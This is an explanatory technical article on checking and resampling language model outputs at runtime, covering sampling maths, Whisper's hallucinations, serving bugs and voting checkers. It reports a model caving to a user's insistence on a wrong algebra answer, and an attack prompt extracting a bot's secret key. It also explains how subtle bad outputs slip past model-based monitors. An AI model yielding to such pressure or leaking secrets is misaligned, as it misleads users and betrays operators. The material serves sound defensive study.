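# Runtime self-checking and resampling of language model outputs

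## What a runtime check does and why it comes last

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train these models to give true, readable and harmless answers, and they mostly succeed. A runtime check is software meant to catch the answers that still fall short. It examines an answer after the model produces it and before a person reads it or another program acts on it. The system releases an answer that passes. If an answer fails, the system can hold it back, draw a new one from the same model, or send the request to a different model.

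An *aberrant generation* is an output that departs from what the developer intends because it is garbled, false, harmful or out of character. The *generator* is the model that produces the output, and the *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects it, from a one-line rule to a second large model. *Resampling* means drawing a new output for the same request after a rejection.

### Sampling, temperature and scale

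Resampling makes sense only because the same request can produce different answers. Models work in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software appends the drawn token to the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text. $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at $T = 1$. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, from 9:1 to 81:1, and the less likely token's probability falls to about 1.2%. Doubling it to 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3:1, and that probability rises to 25%. At $T = 0$ the formula is undefined, and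 by convention the software always takes the top-scoring token.

Operators usually exclude the least likely tokens as well. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a cumulative probability threshold. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical values. This removes most absurd choices, but a long answer requires many draws. If each token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of derailing the text, this would happen in about 1% of 1,000-token answers.

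Rates far lower than that still matter for a large service. A failure that occurs in one answer in a million would happen about 1,000 times a day in a service that gives a billion answers a day. A developer who tried 1,000 questions before release would have had roughly a 0.1% chance of seeing it. These sizes are realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day.

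### Occasional and persistent failures

A failure rate of one in a million is an average, and it can describe two very different services. In one, every request has the same one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer. In the other, one request in a million always gets a bad answer and the rest never do. At a billion requests a day, both services produce 1,000 bad answers. If the checker notices the bad answers, a single redraw removes practically all of them in the first service but none in the second, because the same request fails again.

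Jones and colleagues define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled output shows a given behaviour. They estimate it by sampling the query many times or by calculating it from the model's token probabilities. A failure is *occasional* if this probability is well below 1, so that a new draw can remove it, and *persistent* if it appears in nearly every draw. There is no sharp line between the two, and real traffic contains the whole range.

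Many of the queries in their experiments had small but non-zero probabilities of failure, often under 1%, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training) that the model refused on most draws. But they also found that risk is often concentrated in the queries with the highest probabilities. How much this hurts resampling depends on how high those probabilities are, since a redraw will usually fix a query that fails 5% of the time but will rarely fix one that fails 95% of the time.

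In their paper, they forecast risk by fitting a curve to the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set and extrapolating it to a larger deployment. When they extrapolated from 900 samples to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A developer can learn from such a forecast that some answer will go wrong, but finding out which one requires checking the answers.

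### Where aberrant generations come from

The simplest cause is a sampling accident, where the model gives most of the probability to good continuations but sampling happens to pick a bad one. Such failures are occasional almost by definition.

Faults in the serving software, which runs the model, are less familiar. They can occur even when the model's weights (the numbers set during training) are sound. The best-documented case is a set of three overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

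The earliest was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a much longer input length. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. The share grew after a routine load-balancing change and peaked at 16% in the worst hour of August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Around 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

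On August 25, a misconfiguration caused servers with Google's TPU chips to give high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. At about the same time, a change to the sampling code exposed a compiler bug. The bug affected a step meant to find the most probable tokens quickly, and sometimes caused it to discard the most probable one.

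A redraw would have been more likely to help with the compiler bug than with the routing bug. The compiler bug depended on incidental factors such as how many requests the server was processing together, so a prompt that failed once had a fair chance of working on a second draw. The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to reach the same wrong server, so a retry would probably have gone there too. A failure can therefore persist for a particular user even when nothing is wrong with the model.

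Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem for weeks, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake and so still scored normally. A rule can easily catch stray Thai characters, and the company added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, but a general loss of quality leaves no comparable sign for a rule to detect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a later wave of complaints to three changes in the products built around the model, which did not affect the model's API.

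The other two causes lie in the weights. One is what researchers loosely call a false belief. The model learned a wrong date or formula from its training data, and it gives that answer with high probability every time. The other is trained-in bad behaviour, a habit that training rewarded or demonstrated but the developer did not want.

Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, had such a habit during development. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that it inserted plausible but almost always wrong names for speakers. Many transcripts in its training data name the speaker, so the model had learned to supply a name even when the audio gave no clue to it. Resampling would most likely have produced another made-up name. The developers removed the habit by training the model further on transcripts without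 speaker labels.

### The loop

A runtime check sits in a short loop:

1. The generator produces an output.
2. The checker accepts or rejects it.
3. If the checker accepts, the system releases the output. If it rejects, the system responds: it blocks the answer, resamples (usually with a limit on attempts), or turns to some other source for an answer.

The checker can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is a bad output that it lets through, and a *false rejection* is a good output that it blocks. The term "false positive" means a false acceptance in work on verifiers but a false rejection in work on content filters. Making a given checker stricter generally reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

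Apart from fixed rules, there are three kinds of checker. In *self-critique*, the generator evaluates its own output. In a *consistency check*, the system draws several samples for one request and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. The third kind uses a second model to evaluate the output, such as an *output classifier* trained to label text as allowed or not allowed.

Engineers call the output check the last defence because it runs after training has shaped the model's probabilities and any input filter has passed the request. Any failure it misses reaches the reader. Training and input filtering can't catch a sampling accident or a server fault on a harmless request, because the bad text doesn't exist yet. The output check examines the actual answer, but its mix of cases is harder than the raw error rate suggests, because it receives the failures that the earlier stages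 did not prevent.

The pattern is much older than language models. *System structure for software fault tolerance* (Randell, 1975) described the *recovery block*, in which a program runs its main routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the test fails, the program restores the saved state and tries an alternative routine. The method was meant to handle "residual design inadequacies" in software as well as hardware breakdowns, and running the same routine again does not help against a design mistake. Because a language model that samples at random can give a different output each time, running it again can recover from occasional failures, but persistent failures still require a different routine.

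### Whisper: an early loop and what got past it

Whisper is old by 2026 standards, but it implements the whole loop in a few lines, and outsiders have measured its failures unusually well. It is also still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes it as the recogniser that people actually run, regardless of leaderboard rankings, and notes that later systems such as Distil-Whisper were trained on its transcripts.

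The part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model that takes audio as input, in windows of 30 seconds. Radford and colleagues start at temperature 0 and use beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial transcripts in play instead of one. Then two tests run on the result:

- **Repetition.** The program compresses the text with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. Repetitive text shrinks a lot, so a compression ratio above 2.4 suggests that the model has fallen into a loop.
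- **Low confidence.** The program averages the log-probabilities of the tokens. An average below −1 means, with natural logarithms, that the typical token had a probability under about 37%.

If either test flags the output, the program decodes the window again at temperature 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0, for at most six passes including the first. The model can also output a special token for "no speech". That token's probability alone wasn't a reliable enough sign of silence, so the program treats a window as silent when the probability exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1.

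The paper's results don't show a clear benefit from the retries. Across seven collections of long recordings, beam search lowered the average word error rate from 11.0% to 10.6%. Adding the temperature retries didn't change the reported rate on any of the seven, and the silence rule then lowered the average to 10.2%. Perhaps retries rarely happened once beam search was in place. Word error rate is also a poor measure of their benefit, since one invented sentence in a hundred clips barely changes it. Radford and colleagues call the heuristics a "workaround" and list repeat loops and entirely invented transcripts among the errors that remained.

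In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used a consistency check as a research tool to look for text that Whisper had invented. In April and May 2023, they ran 13,140 short audio segments twice through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper, with default settings. The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and from a control group. They then reviewed by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human transcript.

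They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. In one segment, the speaker talks about bread and peanut butter. One transcript of it added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other added sticks dipped in egg wash. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as made-up violence, false health details or links to websites that nobody had mentioned. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% of segments from other speakers. The recordings of speakers with aphasia also had much longer stretches without speech.

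Such text could pass Whisper's tests because neither test compares the text with the audio. A fluent sentence about butter doesn't repeat itself, and each word is likely given the words before it.

The counts also allow a rough estimate of how often a redraw would have fixed a bad transcript. Since 187 segments yielded 312 bad transcripts over two runs, 125 segments must have failed both times and 62 only once. For 250 of the 312 bad transcripts, or 80%, the other run on the same segment also failed, though with different wording. The true figure is probably higher, because the method could not detect a segment that produced the same invention twice.

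It is unclear why the wording changed at all, since the temperature was set to 0. Koenecke and colleagues suspect Whisper's reliance on language modelling. The retry mechanism may also be responsible. If the hosted service ran the published heuristics, it resampled any segment that failed a test, using temperatures above 0, which make the output partly random.

In December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. The researchers attributed the drop to an update of Whisper in late November. A follow-up audit by the same group, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), found invented text in Whisper's output at a rate of at least 0.9%. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. The audit found no cases in five competing services. Its transcripts date from October 2023, before the update,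 so it does not show that the problem came back.

Newer measurements focus on audio without speech, where any output is an error. Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that Whisper still invents text and falls into loops on such audio despite its built-in heuristics. Whisper large-v3 returned text for 40.3% of their clips, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), which describes the invented text as systematic rather than random. The same phrases recur so often that Barański and colleagues compiled a list of them for filtering.

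On another set of non-speech audio, the rate for large-v3 was 86.88%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activations as it processed the sound, without resampling. This slightly reduced the model's accuracy on real speech.

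## The arithmetic of checking and redrawing

For a single request, three rates determine the results of checking and redrawing. The generator produces a bad output with probability $b$. The checker accepts a good output with probability $a_g$ and a bad one with probability $a_b$, so $a_b$ is the false-acceptance rate and $1-a_g$ is the false-rejection rate.

### One check

A draft gets through if it is good and the checker accepts it, which happens with probability $(1-b)\,a_g$, or if it is bad and the checker accepts it anyway, with probability $b\,a_b$. The chance that a given draft gets through is the sum of the two:

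$$A = (1-b)\,a_g + b\,a_b$$

The failure rate among released outputs is the bad part of that sum:

$$F = \frac{b\,a_b}{(1-b)\,a_g + b\,a_b}$$

$F$ does not depend on the number of redraws, because each redraw comes from the same distribution as the first draft. An output that passes on the tenth attempt is just as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first. Redrawing still gives the user an answer where plain blocking would give none.

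The same result is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{F}{1-F} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{a_b}{a_g}$$

A check multiplies the odds of a bad output by $a_b/a_g$, where $a_b$ and $a_g$ are the fractions of bad and good drafts it accepts. Suppose 10% of drafts are bad and the checker accepts 95% of good drafts and 5% of bad ones. The odds fall from 1:9 to 1:171, so 0.58% of released outputs are bad. A checker that accepts good and bad drafts equally often adds computation but leaves the odds unchanged.

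The average number of drafts per released output is $1/A$. If one check costs $c$ times as much as one draft, the expected cost per released output, measured in drafts, is

$$C = \frac{1+c}{A}$$

In the example, $A$ is 0.86, so if each check takes a tenth as much compute as a draft, the total is 1.28 times the compute for an unchecked answer.

With a limit of $m$ attempts, the chance of releasing a good output is

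$$(1-F)\,\bigl(1-(1-A)^m\bigr)$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a more general version of this formula that also covers several generators. As $m$ grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at $1-F$, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling.

False rejections matter more when attempts are scarce. Iyengar tested this on recorded runs of a coding agent that repairs real software faults, with a language model judging each repair. With one attempt per fault, rejecting repairs scored below 0.5 lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some correct repairs were rejected and there were no further attempts to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which picks a setting from a small labelled sample, used no checker for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The test counted an empty answer as a failure,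 so the filter might still be useful for a service where releasing a bad repair is worse than releasing none.

### Several votes

A language model acting as checker can give different verdicts on the same output, because it too samples at random. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, make use of this in a method they call Repeated Checking with Regeneration. The system asks for $n$ independent verdicts on each draft, releases the draft if at least $k$ of them approve, and otherwise draws a new one. If a draft wins each vote with probability $a$, it passes with probability

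$$p(n,k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, a^i (1-a)^{n-i}$$

The earlier formulas still hold if the passing probabilities $p_g$ and $p_b$, calculated from $a_g$ and $a_b$, replace the single-vote rates and $nc$ replaces $c$. Voting helps because, over many votes, the share of approvals settles near the draft's own acceptance rate. A threshold between $a_b$ and $a_g$ therefore separates good drafts from bad ones more sharply as the number of votes grows.

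Watts and Sokol tried the method on two tasks, each built around a single prompt. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a short algebra problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, GPT-3.5 Turbo played a customer service bot with a secret key, and an attack prompt made it reveal the key in 11 of 50 trials (22%). They then had checkers of the same model generation judge every response 50 times to measure the acceptance rates. Both generators are now old, but their age doesn't affect the arithmetic.

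| | Algebra | Secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts, $b$ | 62% | 22% |
| Good drafts approved per vote, $a_g$ | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| Bad drafts approved per vote, $a_b$ | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Cost of one vote, in drafts, $c$ | 0.29 | 1.41 |

For the full test, they ran each system with six votes per draft until it had released 1,000 outputs. The algebra system needed 2,405 drafts, and 15.6% of its released answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 13.4% to 17.8%). Each released answer cost, on average, 6.61 times as much as an unchecked one. The customer service system needed 1,137 drafts and released 32 leaks, a failure rate of 3.2% (2.3% to 4.5%). The paper gives no measured cost for this run, but the draft count and the cost per vote imply about 10.8 times the cost of an unchecked answer. Votes were expensive here because each needed a second model call to turn the checker's reasoning into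 a yes or no.

The paper's stated threshold of $k = 4$ approvals out of six cannot be right. The paper reports failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% from its simpler prediction method, which is the formula above. The formula gives exactly those figures with three approvals, but 3.7% and 0.35% with four. The draft count also suggests three, since 1,000 released algebra answers should take about 2,340 drafts at that threshold and about 3,180 at four. The error probably comes from the 2024 version of Watts and Sokol's paper, which already contained the secret-key experiment. In that version, $k$ counts disapprovals and four of them trigger a redraw, so a draft passes with three approvals. The later version redefines $k$ as the number of approvals but keeps the value at 4.

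The difference of one vote is large, as the formula shows for the algebra task:

| Approvals needed | Predicted failure rate | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 62% | 1.0 |
| 1 of 1 | 32% | 3.2 |
| 2 of 2 | 12% | 6.9 |
| 3 of 4 | 6.5% | 7.6 |
| 3 of 6 | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| 4 of 6 | 3.7% | 8.8 |

Watts and Sokol chose a rule that they knew to be inefficient, so that 1,000 outputs would contain enough failures to count.

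### Uneven acceptance rates

The simple formula treats all bad outputs as equally easy to catch. In practice, some are obvious and others usually get past the checker. Suppose that 90% of drafts are good, and the checker accepts them 95% of the time. Another 9% are obviously bad, and the checker accepts them 1% of the time. The last 1% are subtly bad, and the checker accepts them 90% of the time.

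Of all drafts, 85.5% are good and pass one check, 0.09% are obviously bad and pass, and 0.9% are subtly bad and pass, so 1.14% of released outputs are bad. If release requires five unanimous approvals, obviously bad drafts almost never pass, but a subtly bad one still passes with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, and a good one with probability $0.95^5$, or 77%. The four extra checks lower the failure rate among released outputs to 0.84%, a reduction of only about a quarter.

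The average acceptance rate across all bad drafts is 9.9%, but raising that average to the fifth power underestimates the failure rate after five checks by a factor of about 6,000. The result, $0.099^5$, is about one in 100,000, which would put the failure rate at 0.00014%. This is too low because the first check already changes the mix, raising the share of subtle failures from a tenth of the bad drafts to nine-tenths of those that pass.

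Watts and Sokol know about this problem and offer a second estimator. It gives every sampled response $j$ its own measured acceptance rate, calculates each one's passing probability $p_j$, and only then adds them up:

$$F = \frac{\sum_j b_j\,p_j(n,k)}{\sum_j p_j(n,k)}$$

Here $b_j$ is 1 for a bad response and 0 for a good one. This estimator predicted failure rates of 17.2% and 4.2% for the two runs, both inside the measured intervals. The simpler estimator predicted 2.2% for the secret-key task, which is just outside the measured interval.

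The simple estimator did worse on the secret-key run than the headline figures suggest. The system rejected 137 of the 1,137 drafts, 136 of them correctly, and passed another 32 that contained a leak. In total, 168 drafts, or 15%, contained a leak, well below the 22% in the earlier sample. The six-vote check missed 19% of these leaks, whereas the simple estimator predicts 8% and the second estimator implies about 16%. The final failure rate was close to the prediction partly because the bot happened to leak less often. At the original leak rate, with the check still missing 19% of leaks, about 5% of released outputs would have contained one.

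Iyengar found the same unevenness at a larger scale, using stored verdicts from eight language models that had judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A single verdict from a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote of nine verdicts raised these figures only to 95.5% and 53.4%. It would have accepted nearly all the correct answers if each had had the same chance of being accepted at every vote. A third of the wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes it almost certain, rather than just probable, that these will be accepted.

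More votes sometimes help. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 drafts per question, this raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points. By the odds formula, extra votes lower the failure rate only if they reduce the ratio $p_b/p_g$. An operator has to measure this on labelled examples, because with the same judges, extra votes reduced the ratio on one set of questions but not on the other.

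### One failure in a trillion

If the best $n$ and $k$ are chosen for each compute budget, both estimators predict that the failure rate falls exponentially with compute. Watts and Sokol extrapolate these curves a long way, to a failure rate of one in a trillion. The simpler estimator predicts that reaching this rate would take 50 times the compute of an unchecked answer for the algebra task and 41 times for the secret key task. The second estimator predicts 109 and 160 times, respectively.

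Those figures come from 100 sampled responses in the first task, of which 62 were bad, and 50 in the second, of which 11 were bad. With only 11 bad responses, we can learn very little about rare kinds of bad response. A type of leak that made up a fifth of all leaks would have had a 9% chance of not appearing among those 11.

Suppose one draft in 10,000 reveals the key in a form that checkers approve as readily as a harmless reply. A sample of 50 drafts would include none of these 99.5% of the time, and both estimators would then leave them out. Voting can't remove them, because it doesn't lower their odds relative to good drafts. The failure rate would stop falling at about one in 7,800, more than 100 million times the promised rate, however many votes the operator used.

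Their proof covers this case through its main condition, which is that the single output with the highest approval rate is safe. If so, the failure rate can fall exponentially, because raising the votes and threshold together makes the process release that output almost exclusively. If the most-approved output is bad, the process increasingly releases that bad output instead. In the worked example above, suppose the checker accepts the subtle failures 99% of the time, slightly more often than the good drafts. Requiring five unanimous checks then leaves 1.35% of outputs bad, and requiring fifty leaves 8%. Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can guarantee the condition when the set of possible responses is so large, and they recommend new experiments before any high-stakes use.

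Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give a broader reason to distrust the extrapolation. They study rejection sampling, which is the loop described here, with a checker that gives scores, so an operator can choose any threshold. They prove that performance with a lot of computing generally can't be predicted from performance with a little, and their experiments with Qwen and Llama models on maths problems support this. With a very strict threshold, performance depends on the few highest-scoring outputs, and a small test contains hardly any of them.

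Testing the one-in-a-trillion figure directly isn't practical either. When a system shows no failures in $N$ outputs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/N$, so confirming the figure would take about three trillion clean outputs. A clean run of 1,000 would only have supported an upper limit of about 0.3%. The estimators are useful for choosing between rules in the range that the data cover, such as 15% against 4%.

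### When requests differ in difficulty

So far $b$ has been a fixed number, but across a service it varies from request to request, and the redraws go mostly to the requests where it is high. For instance, most of Whisper's invented transcripts came from recordings that failed on both runs.

Suppose a generator always answers 95 of 100 requests correctly and the other five wrongly, and a checker accepts every good answer and 5% of bad ones. With one attempt per request, the system releases 95 good answers and on average 0.25 bad ones, a failure rate of 0.26%. With up to 20 attempts, it releases an average of 3.2 bad answers, and the rate is 3.3%. With no limit on attempts, all five bad answers are eventually released and the rate is 5%, the same as with no checker. The overall rate rises because more of the five requests that the generator always gets wrong receive an answer, while the failure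 rate among released answers to each individual request stays the same.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this effect with programs. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote at least 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of small Python exercises. The checker was the exercise's original set of unit tests (short programs that run the code on known cases), and a much larger set of tests determined which solutions were actually correct. Redrawing can't lower the chance that the checker accepts a given bad program, and the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and kept redrawing on the hard ones.

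They also gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave 0 for no answer. Extra drafts carried no penalty. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, and across their settings it was often under ten. At that penalty, another attempt is worthwhile only if a draft that passes is more than 80% likely to be correct, and each failed attempt is evidence that the task is hard. For some weak models and high penalties, the best number of attempts was zero. But with the Code Llama models, the wrong share grew slowly, and much higher limits made sense when the penalty was low.

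Stroebl and colleagues also concluded that no number of redraws lets a weak model match a strong one if the strong model's first answers are correct more often than the weak model's accepted outputs.

Later work supports the main finding on newer models. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped maths problems by how many attempts it took to get an answer past an automatic checker, then had human experts review a sample of the passing answers. The experts judged 28% of the answers wrong when it took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models doing the same review showed the same upward trend, but one flagged only about half as many errors as the experts and the other about a quarter, so an operator who used them to audit the loop would have underestimated the error rate.

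Iyengar repeated the unit-test experiment with 17 models and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This share of wrong programs that pass is $a_b$, and it is higher for strong models because their mistakes are subtler. Iyengar presents the result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the scatter plot of models in their paper shows $F$, the share of passing programs that are wrong. $F$ is higher for weak models because they write so many more wrong programs, so the two results are compatible even though they look like opposites. If the tests accept every correct program, a model that is wrong 90% of the time with $a_b$ at 1.5% ends up with 12% of its accepted programs wrong, while a model that is wrong 10% of the time with $a_b$ at 31% ends up with 3.3%.

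A mixed workload also needs more drafts than the formula for a single request suggests. If half of all requests have a 90% chance of an accepted draft and the other half have 1%, the average is 51 drafts per answer, because the hard half needs about 100 each. Applying the formula to the average chance, 45.5%, would give only 2.2. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that for the spread of difficulty usually seen in language models, the expected number of attempts is infinite if the loop never gives up. For a small Llama model on HumanEval, ten times as many attempts cut the share of unsolved tasks only by a factor of about 2.2. A real checker that sometimes accepts bad answers keeps the expected number finite, but only because a bad answer eventually gets through.

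Their remedy is to try each request once, move the failures to the back of the queue, and repeat. They prove that this order solves the most problems for a given budget when nothing is known in advance about which are hard. On a set of real software faults, it needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than finishing each problem before starting the next. This works for batch jobs, and a chat service with a user waiting can get part of the benefit by setting a low limit on attempts.

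Information about difficulty helps further, but only with a good checker. After $k$ failures, the value of one more attempt on a request with success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)^k$, which is highest at $p = 1/(k+1)$. Hopeless requests should therefore get few attempts, but many published methods give them the most. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) used a related model's past results on the same problems to allocate redraws, which raised the share solved on the hardest workload from 14% to 27%. The gain persisted when the checker rejected 20% of correct answers but nearly disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. Bae leaves open whether the effect sizes carry over to frontier reasoning models.

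### Sound checkers

Everything changes if $a_b$ is exactly zero. A *sound* checker never accepts a bad output, so $F$ is zero whatever the generator does, and false rejections cost only extra drafts. The chance of success within $m$ attempts is then

$$1-\bigl(1-(1-b)\,a_g\bigr)^m$$

and it approaches 1 for any request that the generator can ever get right in a form the checker accepts. Take a generator that succeeds once in 1,000 tries, with a checker that accepts every correct answer. If the checker is sound, 5,000 attempts give a correct answer 99.3% of the time. If it has a false-acceptance rate of just 1%, then 91% of the answers it releases are wrong.

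The standard example is a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. Stroebl and colleagues exclude proof checkers from their negative results for this reason, and it is also why drawing thousands of attempts makes sense in formal mathematics. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, and somebody still has to translate the original question into one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including statements so badly written that proving them shows nothing. It also cites a system that automatically translates answers into Lean before proving them, and 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were correct.

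Few outputs of a general assistant have a sound checker. A parser can establish that an output is valid JSON, a common data format, but not that the data in it are true. Unit tests cover only the cases someone wrote. Rules that compare a final answer with a known solution come close to soundness, and Gupta and Joshi report one such checker on MATH-500 with no false acceptances and 10.4% false rejections. But a live service can't use these rules because it doesn't have the solution.

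### Measured error rates of model-based checkers

The remaining general-purpose option is to use other language models as checkers, but their false-acceptance rates are mostly far from zero. The table gives figures from Gupta and Joshi's synthesis of October 2026, plus Iyengar's for a single verdict. The last two columns apply the formulas for one check to a generator whose outputs are bad 10% of the time.

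| Checker and material | False acceptance | False rejection | Bad outputs left | Drafts per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight judges at random, MATH-500 | 50.7% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 1.13 |
| Language model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 1.27 |
| Weak judge with a scoring guide, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 1.14 |
| Weak judge with a scoring guide, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 1.18 |
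| AceMath-7B-RM, maths | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 1.82 |

These rates aren't directly comparable. The two judges with scoring guides each assessed single criteria, and their verdicts were checked against those of a panel of stronger models. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths answers, was tested on wrong answers that researchers had made by corrupting correct ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The synthesis mainly covers checkers used in training, which often have a reference answer. A runtime checker usually doesn't, so it will probably make errors more often.

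Most of these checkers tend to accept answers, while AceMath-7B-RM strongly tends to reject them. In a loop that can redraw, rejecting a correct answer does much less harm than accepting a wrong one. AceMath-7B-RM rejects nearly two in five correct answers, yet it would leave the fewest failures in the table while requiring less than twice as many drafts.

A stronger checking model helps up to a point. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares small open models with frontier models as judges of written proofs. The small models accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but their rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. One strict prompt brought false acceptances close to zero for most models. A model could reach that low rate either by finding the errors or by rejecting most proofs, and a checker that rejects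 most proofs would keep the loop redrawing with little benefit.

A checker has no fixed error rate, because the rate depends on what the generator produces. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems without reference solutions. Errors from stronger generators were harder to detect. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the figures, false acceptance rose from 32% with the weakest generators to 83% with the strongest. False rejection depended instead on problem difficulty, rising from 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems to 49% in the hardest.

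An operator who upgrades the generator but keeps the old checker may therefore gain less than expected. When GPT-4o checked the outputs of both the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the accuracy gap between them shrank by three-quarters.

Calibration explains some of this. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to check answers from two Llama models of different sizes. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from the larger Llama more often than those from the smaller one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the pattern disappeared. An operator can make this correction if the checker returns a score, but not if it is a fixed set of tests. In either case, the operator has to measure both acceptance rates again on labelled outputs from the new generator before relying on the old failure estimate.

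## Asking the model to check its own output

The most convenient checker is the model that wrote the draft. It is already running, it needs no further training, and a developer can change what it checks for by rewriting a prompt. The software sends the draft back to the model with a question or a list of rules, and the model gives a verdict or writes a critique and a revised draft.

### A yes-or-no check

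NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language model applications, includes a simple version of the first kind. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* gives the prompts. After the model writes a response, the software pastes it into a new prompt containing a yes-or-no question about whether the output is illegal, unethical or harmful to any person. If the answer is yes, the standard flow withholds the response and sends the user a stock refusal, without sampling another response.

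A longer version of the prompt adds the user's message and a list of rules, such as that the response should answer the user's input and contain no abusive language or personal information. The short prompt is faster and uses fewer tokens, but it relies on the model's own notion of "unethical". NVIDIA says the longer one is more robust. One of its rules requires the response to be "non-controversial", and an accurate answer about a disputed subject could easily break that rule.

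NVIDIA warns that the check's performance is "strongly dependent" on how well the model follows the prompt. It tells developers to treat the prompts as a starting point and to use a purpose-built safety model if their own model does not follow the prompts reliably. The documentation gives no error rates, so each developer has to measure them.

The software allows 1,024 tokens for the check by default. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can use them all before it reaches a verdict. The software treats an empty verdict as unsafe, so it can block a good response.

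### Critique and revision

A revision carries a risk that a verdict does not, because the model can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let $b$ again be the share of drafts that are wrong. If a revision repairs a wrong answer with probability $r$ and spoils a right one with probability $d$, accuracy changes by

$$b\,r - (1-b)\,d$$

Revision therefore helps only if $r/d$ is greater than $(1-b)/b$. For revision to help a model that is right 95.5% of the time, the model has to be more than 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A model that is wrong two-thirds of the time benefits even if it is almost twice as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

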